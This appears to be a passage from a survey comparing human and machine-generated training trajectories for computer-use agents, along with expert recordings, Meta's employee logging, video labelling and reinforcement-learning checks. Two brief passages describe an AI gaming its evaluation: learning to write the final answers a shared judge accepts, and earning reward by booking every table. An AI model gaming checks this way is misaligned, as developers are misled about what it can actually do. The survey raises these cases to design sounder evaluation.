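When human and generated sessions followed the same instructions, training on the generated ones produced the better model on all three benchmarks. In the larger experiment, adding 28,000 human trajectories to the generated ones changed each score by less than a point. Differences that small may be due to chance, since what seems to be the same full mixture scored 21.4 on Online-Mind2Web in this experiment and 21.9 in another test.

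On WebVoyager, the model trained only on 28,000 human sessions scored 7.6 points lower than the one trained only on 2,700. Ten times as much data of the same kind shouldn't make a model worse, so the two experiments probably differed in something else, such as the training settings or how closely the tasks resembled WebVoyager's.

How far the human data falls behind also depends on the benchmark. Training on 1% of the full mixture, or about 1,300 mostly generated trajectories, gave a score of 44.5 on WebVoyager, far above the score from training on 28,000 human sessions. On Online-Mind2Web, the same 1% gave 11.7, slightly below the score from the human sessions.

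### Detours, scrolling and thoughts

Gupta and colleagues offer two explanations for the result of the matched test. The first is that people explore, especially on unfamiliar websites, so their sessions are longer and contain detours. Someone looking for a shop's return policy may open "Orders" and then "Help" before finding the link at the bottom of the page, and behaviour cloning treats both wrong turns as correct actions. Across MolmoWeb's data, full human sessions average 20.8 steps, compared with 11.4 for the single agent's sessions. The second explanation is that Gemini had the accessibility tree, which describes each element even when its purpose isn't obvious on the screen. This probably let it take more direct routes.

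For the larger experiment, they add several more reasons. There were fewer human sessions, and the tasks differed more from those in the benchmarks. Some actions, such as dragging, appear only in the human data and were hard for the model to learn. People's uneven scrolling also adds noise. If annotators scroll by five different distances, equally often and for no visible reason, a model can do no better than give each distance a probability of 0.2. This adds 1.61 to the loss at every scroll, although the choice of distance hardly matters to the task. The generated sessions use a fixed distance, which adds almost nothing to the loss once the model has learned it.

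The thoughts may matter even more than the scrolling, because only Gemini wrote its thoughts as it worked. OpenCUA scored 4.4% without any reasoning traces, which suggests that such traces can affect the result a lot.

### Judges, benchmark websites and step limits

The WebVoyager scores may be circular, because the same judge filtered the generated trajectories and scored the benchmark. A student model trained on trajectories the judge approved could learn to write the kind of final answer the judge tends to accept.

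This can't be the whole explanation, because the lead also appears under a different judge. WebJudge, which runs on another model and ignores the final answer, scored the Online-Mind2Web attempts. The lead on that benchmark is smaller in points but larger in proportion, since 16.8 is nearly twice 9.0, while 53.0 is one and a half times 35.4. WebJudge also accepts many failed attempts, but it could have created this lead only by accepting them at a higher rate for one model than for the other.

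A second worry is that many of the tasks behind the generated data resembled those in the benchmarks. Some of the human tasks did too, but the generated data probably had the advantage in the larger experiment. It had no such advantage in the matched test, because both sets followed the same instructions.

The step limit may have hurt the human-trained models. The larger experiment allowed 30 steps per task, and the matched test probably did as well. Under that limit, a model that has learned to take about 21 steps has about 9 left to recover from mistakes, compared with about 19 for one that takes 11. Gemini itself gained 11 points on WebVoyager when its limit rose from 30 steps to 100. A model trained on long human sessions might gain more, but the published comparisons don't include that test.

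In other ways, the matched test favoured the human data. If the 2,700 sessions in each set had typical lengths, the human set contained about 56,000 actions and the generated set about 31,000. Human sessions also generally cost more, so a comparison with equal budgets would have included more generated sessions.

The two sets differ in who chose the actions, what that person or model could see, how long the sessions were, which actions they contained and when the thoughts were written, so the experiment cannot establish which difference produced the lead. Further experiments could change one of these at a time, for instance by cutting the detours from the human sessions or having Gemini work from screenshots alone. If the shortened human sessions did as well as the generated ones, the detours would explain the lead, rather than the human origin of the data, and an editor could remove them.

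Until someone does this, the test supports only the conclusion that, for training a small model on everyday browsing tasks, sessions from one strong agent worked better than sessions recorded by paid annotators on assigned websites.

### PC Agent-E: human sessions with a model's alternatives

A developer can use both human and generated demonstrations. In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) built PC Agent-E from 312 human sessions on Windows, which two people recorded in one day. Each session took about three minutes. The annotators could discard a session or rewrite its task description to match what they had done. He, Jin and Liu then used fixed rules to remove faulty steps and sessions, along with any task too similar to one in their main test.

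They extended the sessions in three stages:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a thought for every human action, to explain it after the fact.
2. At each step, Claude received the task, the screenshot and a history of the person's earlier actions, and proposed its own next action with a thought. It did this nine times.
3. The person's action and Claude's nine proposals became ten separate training examples.

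If the person opened the File menu to save a document, for example, Claude might propose pressing Ctrl+S or clicking the disk icon. These proposals were not carried out, and the next step always began from the screen that followed the person's own action. The 312 sessions produced 27,000 training examples this way.

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, and tested it on the 141 tasks of WindowsAgentArena-V2. For comparison, they trained the same model by direct distillation, in which a model simply imitates a teacher. The teacher, Claude, attempted each of the 312 training tasks ten times from start to finish, producing 3,120 trajectories.

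| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| 312 human trajectories | 17.2% |
| 3,120 trajectories by Claude | 26.2% |
| 312 human trajectories and 2,808 by Claude | 26.9% |
| 312 human trajectories with nine alternatives per step | 36.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher | 32.6% |

The human sessions alone added only 2.3 points, or about three tasks. They supplied a tenth as many examples as the full method, so this result is weak evidence of how much each example is worth. A fair test would need about 3,120 human sessions, which would take 156 hours to record at three minutes each.

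Of the two ways of combining the sources, adding human sessions to complete sessions by Claude improved on distillation by 0.7 points, or one task, while asking Claude for alternatives along the human route improved on it by almost ten points. The human sessions therefore seem to have been valuable mainly for their screens, which all came from a route that ended in success. When Claude works alone, an early mistake can take it to screens that no sensible session would reach, and everything it does there becomes training data.

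He and colleagues give much the same explanation, but their distillation baseline was weaker than it could have been. They trained it on all ten of Claude's attempts at each task, including the failures. If Claude succeeded as often as it did on the benchmark, about 2,100 of its 3,120 trajectories were failures. Filtering the trajectories with a judge would have removed many of these and might have narrowed the gap.

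PC Agent-E also scored above its teacher, Claude, which few student models have done. But the lead was only about five tasks, and Claude reached 35.4% when it could think at length before acting. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same examples improved only from 5.0% to 6.4%. He et al. found that the data mainly improved the large model's planning, and they think the small one lacked the software knowledge and clicking accuracy to benefit.

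The method was also quick. Collecting the alternatives took three hours because Claude only had to look at saved screenshots. Distillation took about 900 hours, or about 17 minutes per trajectory, because Claude had to operate real virtual machines.

### Comparisons that favour human data

On phones, models trained on human sessions have done better. In *OS-Genesis*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained some models on 1,000 trajectories they had generated and others on 1,000 human ones from AndroidControl. The average success rate with generated data was a little over 80% of the rate with human data.

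This comparison is biased towards the human sessions, which came from the training portion of AndroidControl, one of the benchmarks. The generated sessions covered only 20 of AndroidControl's 833 apps. Some of the human data's lead may therefore come from its similarity to the test, much as MolmoWeb's generated data had an advantage in the larger experiment.

*OS-Genesis* also tested human instructions without human actions. GPT-4o carried out 500 human-written tasks from AndroidControl, and the researchers trained models on the results. These models did worse than models trained on an equal amount of *OS-Genesis* data, for which a model wrote the instructions after exploring the apps. The human-written tasks didn't always fit the state of the phone. For example, a request to delete Tuesday's alarm makes sense on the annotator's phone but not on one with no alarms. Human instructions may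 therefore be most useful together with the sessions in which people carried them out.

The researchers also measured diversity and found that the human instructions were diverse, but the human actions varied less than the generated ones, apparently because people rely on familiar routines. This seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' description of people wandering around websites. The assignments may explain the difference, since AndroidControl's annotators used any app they liked, while MolmoWeb's received tasks on particular websites. AndroidControl's human sessions average 5.5 steps, compared with 6.4 for the generated ones. In both experiments, the source with the shorter sessions produced the better model. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that directness matters more than whether a human chose the actions.

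People have also done better than automated methods at the narrower job of labelling what is on a screen. Feizi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, had annotators carry out more than 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs and then label every visible element in 56,000 screenshots. Their dataset, GroundCUA, averages 64 labelled elements per screen, while the automatically built datasets they compared it with average about 3 to 14.

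One experiment compared five datasets by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on 100,000 examples from each, with identical settings, and testing how well it found the element that an instruction described. GroundCUA gave the highest average score, even when the average excluded the benchmark that shares many of its programs. A language model had written GroundCUA's instructions from the human labels, so the test shows the value of human labels but doesn't measure the value of human-written instructions.

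Two of the other four datasets contained no desktop screens, which put them at a disadvantage on desktop benchmarks. The most similar dataset was the desktop part of OS-Atlas, whose labels come from accessibility trees. Desktop accessibility trees are often incomplete, and automatic methods tend to miss small icons without text, such as the palette that opens a colour picker. Feizi and colleagues' annotators could see and label such icons. Accessibility trees may therefore be a poor source of labels for desktop programs, even if they helped Gemini on websites.

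These experiments measure accuracy on single clicks and don't test whether the labels help with planning a whole task. The sessions behind GroundCUA mainly provided realistic screens.

### When people's behaviour is the target

Detours are noise when the aim is to finish a task, but they matter when predicting what a person will do. Shops want such predictions so they can test a new page design before showing it to customers. *SimTrace* (Lu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) generated shopping sessions for this purpose. Its system reduces the log of a real visit to an outline, such as search, view a product, add it to the cart and leave. An agent then follows the outline in a simulated copy of the shop. This supplies the pages and individual clicks that the log lacks.

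One model was trained on 739 real sessions and another on their 739 generated counterparts, and both predicted whether real shoppers would buy something. On a standard accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, the model trained on real sessions scored 64.4 and the other 65.5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.0 to +5.0, so neither source was clearly better. Two recommendation systems also showed no significant differences between training on 357 real sessions and training on 357 generated ones.

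This result is less surprising than it may seem, because each generated session followed the outline of a real one, including whether the shopper bought anything. The experiment shows that the generated sessions preserved that outline, but not that an agent without one would shop like a person.

Real sessions were more useful than generated ones for predicting a shopper's exact next action. Lu and colleagues trained a model on 50 sessions from OPeRA, a dataset of real shoppers, on generated sessions from their own simulated shops, and on both together. The generated sessions alone raised the untrained model's scores by 12 to 21 points, depending on the measure, but the 50 real ones raised them more. Training on both gave the highest scores, adding another 1.5 to 8.5 points. Only the real sessions came from the same dataset as the test, so the result again cannot separate the effect of human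 origin from the effect of familiarity with the test data.

The table sets out the comparisons.

| Source | Amount | Matching | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, matched | 2,700 each | Instructions and number | Live websites | Generated better on all three benchmarks |
| Gupta and colleagues, larger | 28,000 human, 106,000 generated | Neither tasks nor number | Live websites | Generated better; adding human data made little difference |
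| He and colleagues | 312 human, 3,120 generated | Tasks, not number | Windows tasks | Generated better; human sessions with alternatives best |
| *OS-Genesis* | 1,000 each | Number | Phone tasks | Human better |
| Feizi and colleagues | 100,000 examples each | Number and settings | Locating elements on screen | Human labels better |
| Lu and colleagues, purchases | 739 each | Number and outline of sessions | Predicting purchases | No clear difference |
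| Lu and colleagues, next action | 50 human, plus generated sessions from other shops | Neither shops nor number | Predicting shoppers' actions | Human better; both together best |

### Usefulness and data integrity

Every result in the table measures how well a model performs after learning from the data, not the integrity of the data, and the two can differ widely. For example, an annotator's detour through the "Orders" page may make the model worse even though the clicks and pages were recorded accurately.

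Data that fails the execution check can also improve a model. Nine tenths of the actions in PC Agent-E's training data were never executed, so there is no recorded result to show whether they would have worked. These actions still accounted for most of the improvement. AutoGUIWorld's data, which uses screens drawn by an image generator, also outperformed AgentNet's human demonstrations on scientific programs, probably in part because it covered such software.

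Even sessions without a goal can be useful training data. *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a script to take random actions in real software and cut the results into short sequences. The outcome check hardly applies to these sequences, because there was no task to complete. Adding them to public training data raised a small model's score from 8.4% to 14.3% on a set of web tasks, though only from 7.9% to 8.5% on OSWorld. The experiment did not compare them with an equal amount of human data, and Liu and colleagues say that data collected by agents is still lower in quality than data from expert annotators.

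A benchmark score therefore doesn't show whether the training data is a true record of real sessions. A developer who only wants a better agent may not mind that Claude's suggested clicks never happened. Someone who wants to know whether a shop's checkout accepts a discount code needs a session in which a person or an agent really entered the code and the site responded.

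## Where human recordings are still collected

PC Agent-E's 312 human sessions were useful mainly because they led a model to screens it might not have reached alone. Developers now record people for much the same reason, on hard tasks and in specialist software that agents can't yet handle. They also try to train agents on recordings that people make anyway, such as logs of office work and tutorial videos.

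### Tasks that agents keep failing

In February 2026, Alibaba released GUI-Owl-1.5, a family of agents for phones, browsers and desktops. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how people and models divided the work of collecting the agents' trajectories.

For each kind of app, annotators draw a map of subtasks, with arrows showing which can follow which. A map for restaurant apps might lead from "search for a restaurant" to "choose a date", then to "book a table" or "save for later". A program picks a route through the map and turns it into an instruction, and an agent attempts it on a real device. A separate check for each subtask shows how far the agent got. The pipeline keeps the whole trajectory if the agent completed every subtask. If it completed only the first few, the pipeline cuts the trajectory after the last of these. People record only the tasks that remain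 unsolved after repeated attempts, using the same devices.

An invented example shows how this changes the cost. Suppose a developer wants trajectories for 1,000 tasks. An agent succeeds on half its attempts at 800 tasks and always fails at the other 200, but the developer can't tell in advance which are which. Each automated attempt costs $0.30, and the agent gets up to four per task. A human session costs $9.75, as in the earlier illustration, or twice that for a hard task.

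| | People record every task | People record only what the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attempts | 0 | 2,300 |
| Human sessions | 1,000 | 250 |
| Total cost | $11,700 | $5,078 |
| Cost per trajectory | $11.70 | $5.08 |
| Total cost per hard task covered | $58.50 | $25.39 |

The 250 human sessions cover the 200 hard tasks and 50 easier ones that the agent failed four times by chance. The average cost of a human session rises from $11.70 to $17.55 because people no longer record most of the easy tasks. But if only the hard tasks teach the agent something new, the cost per useful trajectory (last row) falls by more than half.

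The saving depends on an accurate check. If the check accepts 20% of failed attempts, and its errors are independent, about 118 of the 200 hard tasks would pass by mistake within four attempts (1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59) and never reach a person. Checking each subtask separately should make this less likely. The agent also fails some tasks because they are impossible, and people then spend time finding this out, for example when a shop doesn't have the filter a task requires.

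Xu and colleagues describe the human share as "a small amount of manual annotation". The best version of GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 56.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revision of OSWorld. The score doesn't show how much the human sessions contributed, because they were only one of several ingredients.

### Specialist software

Most existing data covers specialist programs poorly, and experts can fill this gap directly. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) released VideoCUA in March 2026, with about 10,000 tasks that experts designed and carried out in 87 open-source desktop programs, including Blender and the accounting program GnuCash. The labelled screenshots in GroundCUA come from the same recordings.

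VideoCUA keeps the full video, about 55 hours at 30 frames per second, and logs every click, drag, scroll and key press to the millisecond. When someone drags a brush across a drawing, screenshots from before and after show the finished stroke but not how the person steered it. A developer can later reduce the video to screenshots and actions, but can't reconstruct the video from screenshots. It is still unknown whether the extra detail produces better agents, and Nayak and colleagues leave the comparison between training on video and training on screenshots to future experiments.

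VideoCUA's sessions average about 20 seconds (55 hours across 10,000 tasks), so they mostly show how to operate a program and show little of how a professional organises an afternoon's work. The five-hour task in the earlier cost illustration is 900 times as long. Using open-source programs allowed the team to publish the data freely, but it excluded the commercial software that many professionals use.

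Nayak and colleagues used the recordings to test OpenCUA's models, which had been trained on AgentNet's more ordinary tasks. The 32-billion-parameter version had to predict the next action from the task, the expert's last five actions and the current screen. In a human review of 576 steps, it chose the right kind of action 85.9% of the time, but when it had to point at an element on the screen, it found the right one only 52.4% of the time. In FreeCAD, for example, it clicked a toolbar icon when it should have right-clicked an item in the list of parts.

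This suggests that labelled screens may help such a model more than further demonstrations would. But the test made planning easier than it is in practice, because the model always saw the expert's correct actions up to that point. An agent working alone would have to choose those earlier actions itself.

Companies also pay professionals to describe their work. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) describes doctors, lawyers and bankers who write tasks and grade answers for hourly pay. It also quotes a September 2025 email in which xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told staff that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions". At least 500 people lost their jobs, but xAI said it would hire more specialist tutors.

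A written description can be more useful than a recording because it applies to many cases. If a financial adviser writes down what a sound retirement plan must contain, a developer can use those criteria to grade thousands of attempts, whereas a recording shows one plan being made. But a recording captures steps that experts often leave out of a description because they no longer notice them, such as a keyboard shortcut or a quick look at a second window.

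### Meta's logging of employees' work

In April 2026, Meta introduced a tool called the Model Capability Initiative to record how its US employees use their work computers. According to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the tool logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. An internal memo said that Meta's models still performed poorly on some ordinary computer tasks, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Meta promised to use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance, and said it had safeguards for sensitive content.

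Such a log also avoids the wage, the largest item in the price of an expert demonstration.

Employees objected that the tool could capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. Some feared that Meta, which was planning to lay off 10% of its workforce from May, would use the data to build their replacements. Meta's employees could not opt out at first, whereas AgentNet's annotators chose to take part and could review a recording before uploading it. heise online's *After protests* reports that some employees handed out flyers, ignored the consent prompt or found ways to disable the tool. TechCentral.ie describes a memo in which a Meta vice president acknowledged that the software drained laptop batteries and used a lot of home internet data.

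In early June, Meta let employees pause the tool for 30 minutes at a time and let some request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). On 22 June, it suspended the programme because sensitive data had become readable across the company. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) lists private conversations and performance data among the exposed material. One employee said the material also included personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

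Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later said a researcher had put the data in the wrong place. He also gave a technical reason for relaxing the rules, quoted in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*: "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing". That reason is plausible, though convenient after weeks of protest. Thousands of people opening the same calendar teach a model little more than a few dozen would, and BrowserForge's developers made a similar argument for covering more websites.

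By September, over 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap the programme. The programme was still suspended, and Meta said participation would be optional if it returned, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

### What a work log lacks

Even a perfectly secure log of office work would be hard to learn from. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShowUI-Aloha* that such recordings run for hours, mix several jobs together and don't mark where one task ends and another begins. For example, an employee might open a budget, answer a message about lunch, look up a train and return to the budget. The clicks would be the same whether the train was an expense to enter in the budget or a private trip.

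Behaviour cloning needs a record of what each person was trying to do, because without an instruction a model can only learn what people usually do on a given screen. If 60% of employees who open the calendar create a meeting and 40% cancel one, the model learns those proportions, which don't help when a user asks it to cancel a meeting.

A language model can guess the instruction after the recording is made. Zhang and colleagues merge the raw events into actions, much as the AgentNet Tool does, and have a model explain each one. In one example, a person types "GITHUB" into the Windows search bar, and the model writes that the user wants to find "and possibly open" the GitHub Desktop program. "Possibly" is fair, because the typing alone doesn't show what the person meant to do next.

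The user starts, stops and names each recording, so their recorder avoids the harder problem of splitting a day's work into tasks. An employee who did this for every task would again be doing extra work for the company, so the log would no longer be free.

Outcomes are also hard to check. An employee may submit an expense claim that looks complete on screen, only for the finance department to reject it a week later. The log of the submission contains no sign of the mistake. HATS tested guessed instructions by having an agent carry them out again, but a company can't safely submit a real expense claim a second time to test an instruction.

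Meta's tool may also not pass the observation check. A click's position means little without the screen it landed on, and the tool took only occasional snapshots. If an employee clicked ten times between two snapshots, most of those clicks would have no matching screen, unless Meta could reconstruct the missing screens from other records.

### Labelling videos with an inverse dynamics model

Tutorial videos avoid some of these problems because they usually have a title that states the task and tend to show the finished result. However, they have no log of the actions, so a viewer sees a menu open but not the click that opened it.

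An inverse dynamics model fills in the missing actions by comparing one screen with the next. In the notation used earlier, behaviour cloning estimates

p(aₜ | I, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ),

while an inverse dynamics model estimates

p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁).

The second problem is much easier because the model's input includes the next screen. On a restaurant's home page, a person could reasonably click any of 30 links. If the next screen shows an empty booking form, the click was almost certainly on "Reservations". A developer can therefore train the inverse dynamics model on a fairly small set of recordings with known actions, use it to label the actions in a much larger set of videos, and then use those videos for behaviour cloning.

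In 2022, OpenAI trained an agent to play the computer game Minecraft using a method called Video PreTraining. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while a program logged their keyboard and mouse input. A model trained on those recordings then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, or roughly 35 hours for each hour of paid recording.

Watch and Learn, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to ordinary software. A program, rather than contractors, produced its labelled set of about 600,000 examples by opening web pages, performing actions and saving the screens before and after each one. The resulting model recognises six actions (click, release, scroll, type, wait and move) and represents a drag as a click, a move and a release. For each pair of screens, it predicts the kind of action and, where necessary, the position or the text.

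Song and colleagues then collected YouTube tutorials for 69 programs. Gemini wrote the search queries and removed unusable parts, such as shots of the presenter's face. This produced 53,125 trajectories, one per video. More than 12,000 were about programming and about 6,000 were about science and data, so the collection covers some of the specialist software that paid annotators rarely record.

On test examples not seen in training, the inverse dynamics model got the whole action right, including its position or text, 91.7% of the time. The figure was 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72.3% for TongUI, an earlier method that has an existing computer-use agent label the actions. Song and colleagues also labelled the same videos with TongUI and trained the same models on both sets of labels. The 2025 scores below are the percentage of tasks completed.

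| Model and benchmark | No added training | TongUI's labels | Watch and Learn's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on OSWorld-Verified | 1.9 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on OSWorld-Verified | 27.3 | 23.8 | 31.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B on WindowsAgentArena | 18.1 | 12.9 | 24.0 |

The videos were identical, so the labels account for the difference. UI-TARS, which had already been trained to use a computer, got worse after training on TongUI's labels and better after training on the more accurate ones. A similar model trained on AgentNet's human sessions scored 4.4% on OSWorld without reasoning traces and 18.5% with them. Watch and Learn's 13.0%, also without traces, falls between these scores, though the models and benchmark versions differed.

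Labelled videos can also help a model without any training, if the model receives a relevant one as an example while it works. For a task about raising the maximum volume in VLC, the system searched YouTube for "vlc increase max volume". Such examples raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 43.9% to 45.5%, a gain of about six tasks. The video frames alone made no difference, and most of the gain came from the reasoning Gemini had added to the labels.

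Accuracy on real tutorials is probably lower than 91.7%, because the test examples came from the same automatic browsing as the training data. Tutorials, by contrast, show desktop programs, and their makers zoom in, cut out waiting time and add narration. Even at 91.7% accuracy, a ten-action trajectory would be free of errors only 42% of the time (0.917¹⁰ ≈ 0.42), if errors were independent.

Some actions also leave too little trace on the screen. Saving a file with Ctrl+S looks much the same as clicking the "Save" icon, and Watch and Learn's six actions don't include keyboard shortcuts. Its model therefore can't recover shortcuts, one of the two skills that Meta specifically wanted from its employees. To capture them, a developer still needs a log made while someone was working. VideoCUA's recordings, which pair video with exact key presses in 87 desktop programs, might make a good labelled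 set for a future inverse dynamics model.

GUI-Owl-1.5's pipeline turns tutorial subtitles into questions and answers about where to find things in a program. It also trains the model on the reverse of inverse dynamics, which means describing the screen that follows a given screen and action. Another model, such as Claude, writes the training descriptions for recorded trajectories. This should help an agent anticipate what a click will do, but the recordings must already include the actions.

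### Writing tasks and checks for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model chooses its own actions, so nobody has to act out the task. People can instead supply the task, a place to practise it and a check for whether an attempt succeeded. To practise booking a table, a model needs a copy of a restaurant's website that resets to the same state before every attempt. The check might look in the site's database for a reservation for two on Friday at 7 pm. It should also confirm that there is exactly one, because otherwise the model could earn its reward by booking every table.

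Xu and colleagues built practice versions of word processors, spreadsheets and popular apps because real apps interrupt agents with CAPTCHAs and don't report whether a subtask is complete. The practice versions report this exactly. When the correct steps are already known, a script can perform them, as in MolmoWeb's scripted walks.

The annotators' maps of subtasks also reduce the human work needed per task. Suppose a map has four stages with five possible subtasks in each, and any subtask can follow any subtask from the previous stage. Someone has to describe only 20 subtasks, each with its own check, to produce 5⁴ = 625 different tasks, whereas recording a demonstration of every task would take 625 sessions. The model can then attempt each task as often as the developer can afford. Many of the 625 tasks will resemble one another, so they are less useful than 625 tasks that people thought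 of separately.

Laboratories seldom publish how they divide their spending on human work, so it is hard to tell how far this shift has gone. Xu and colleagues give the clearest account, in which annotators write the maps and record sessions only for the remaining tasks. Bosworth described a similar future for Meta's staff, in which agents do most of the work and employees "direct, review and help them improve". Models are already taking over part of the new work. Xu and colleagues had AI write code for their practice environments, and an automated system produced SoftwareGym's 182 programs.

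Reinforcement learning still needs demonstrations when a task is too hard for the model to complete even once. GUI-Owl-1.5 learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, and if all of them succeed or all of them fail, there is nothing to compare. With n independent attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of including both successes and failures when the model's success rate is 50%, but only a 34% chance when the rate is 5%. Xu and colleagues address this by making more attempts and choosing a mixed group from them. With 32 attempts, the chance at a 5% success rate rises to 81%. If the success rate is zero, the chance stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. A human demonstration can show the model a route that works, and once the model succeeds occasionally, reinforcement learning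 can improve on that.
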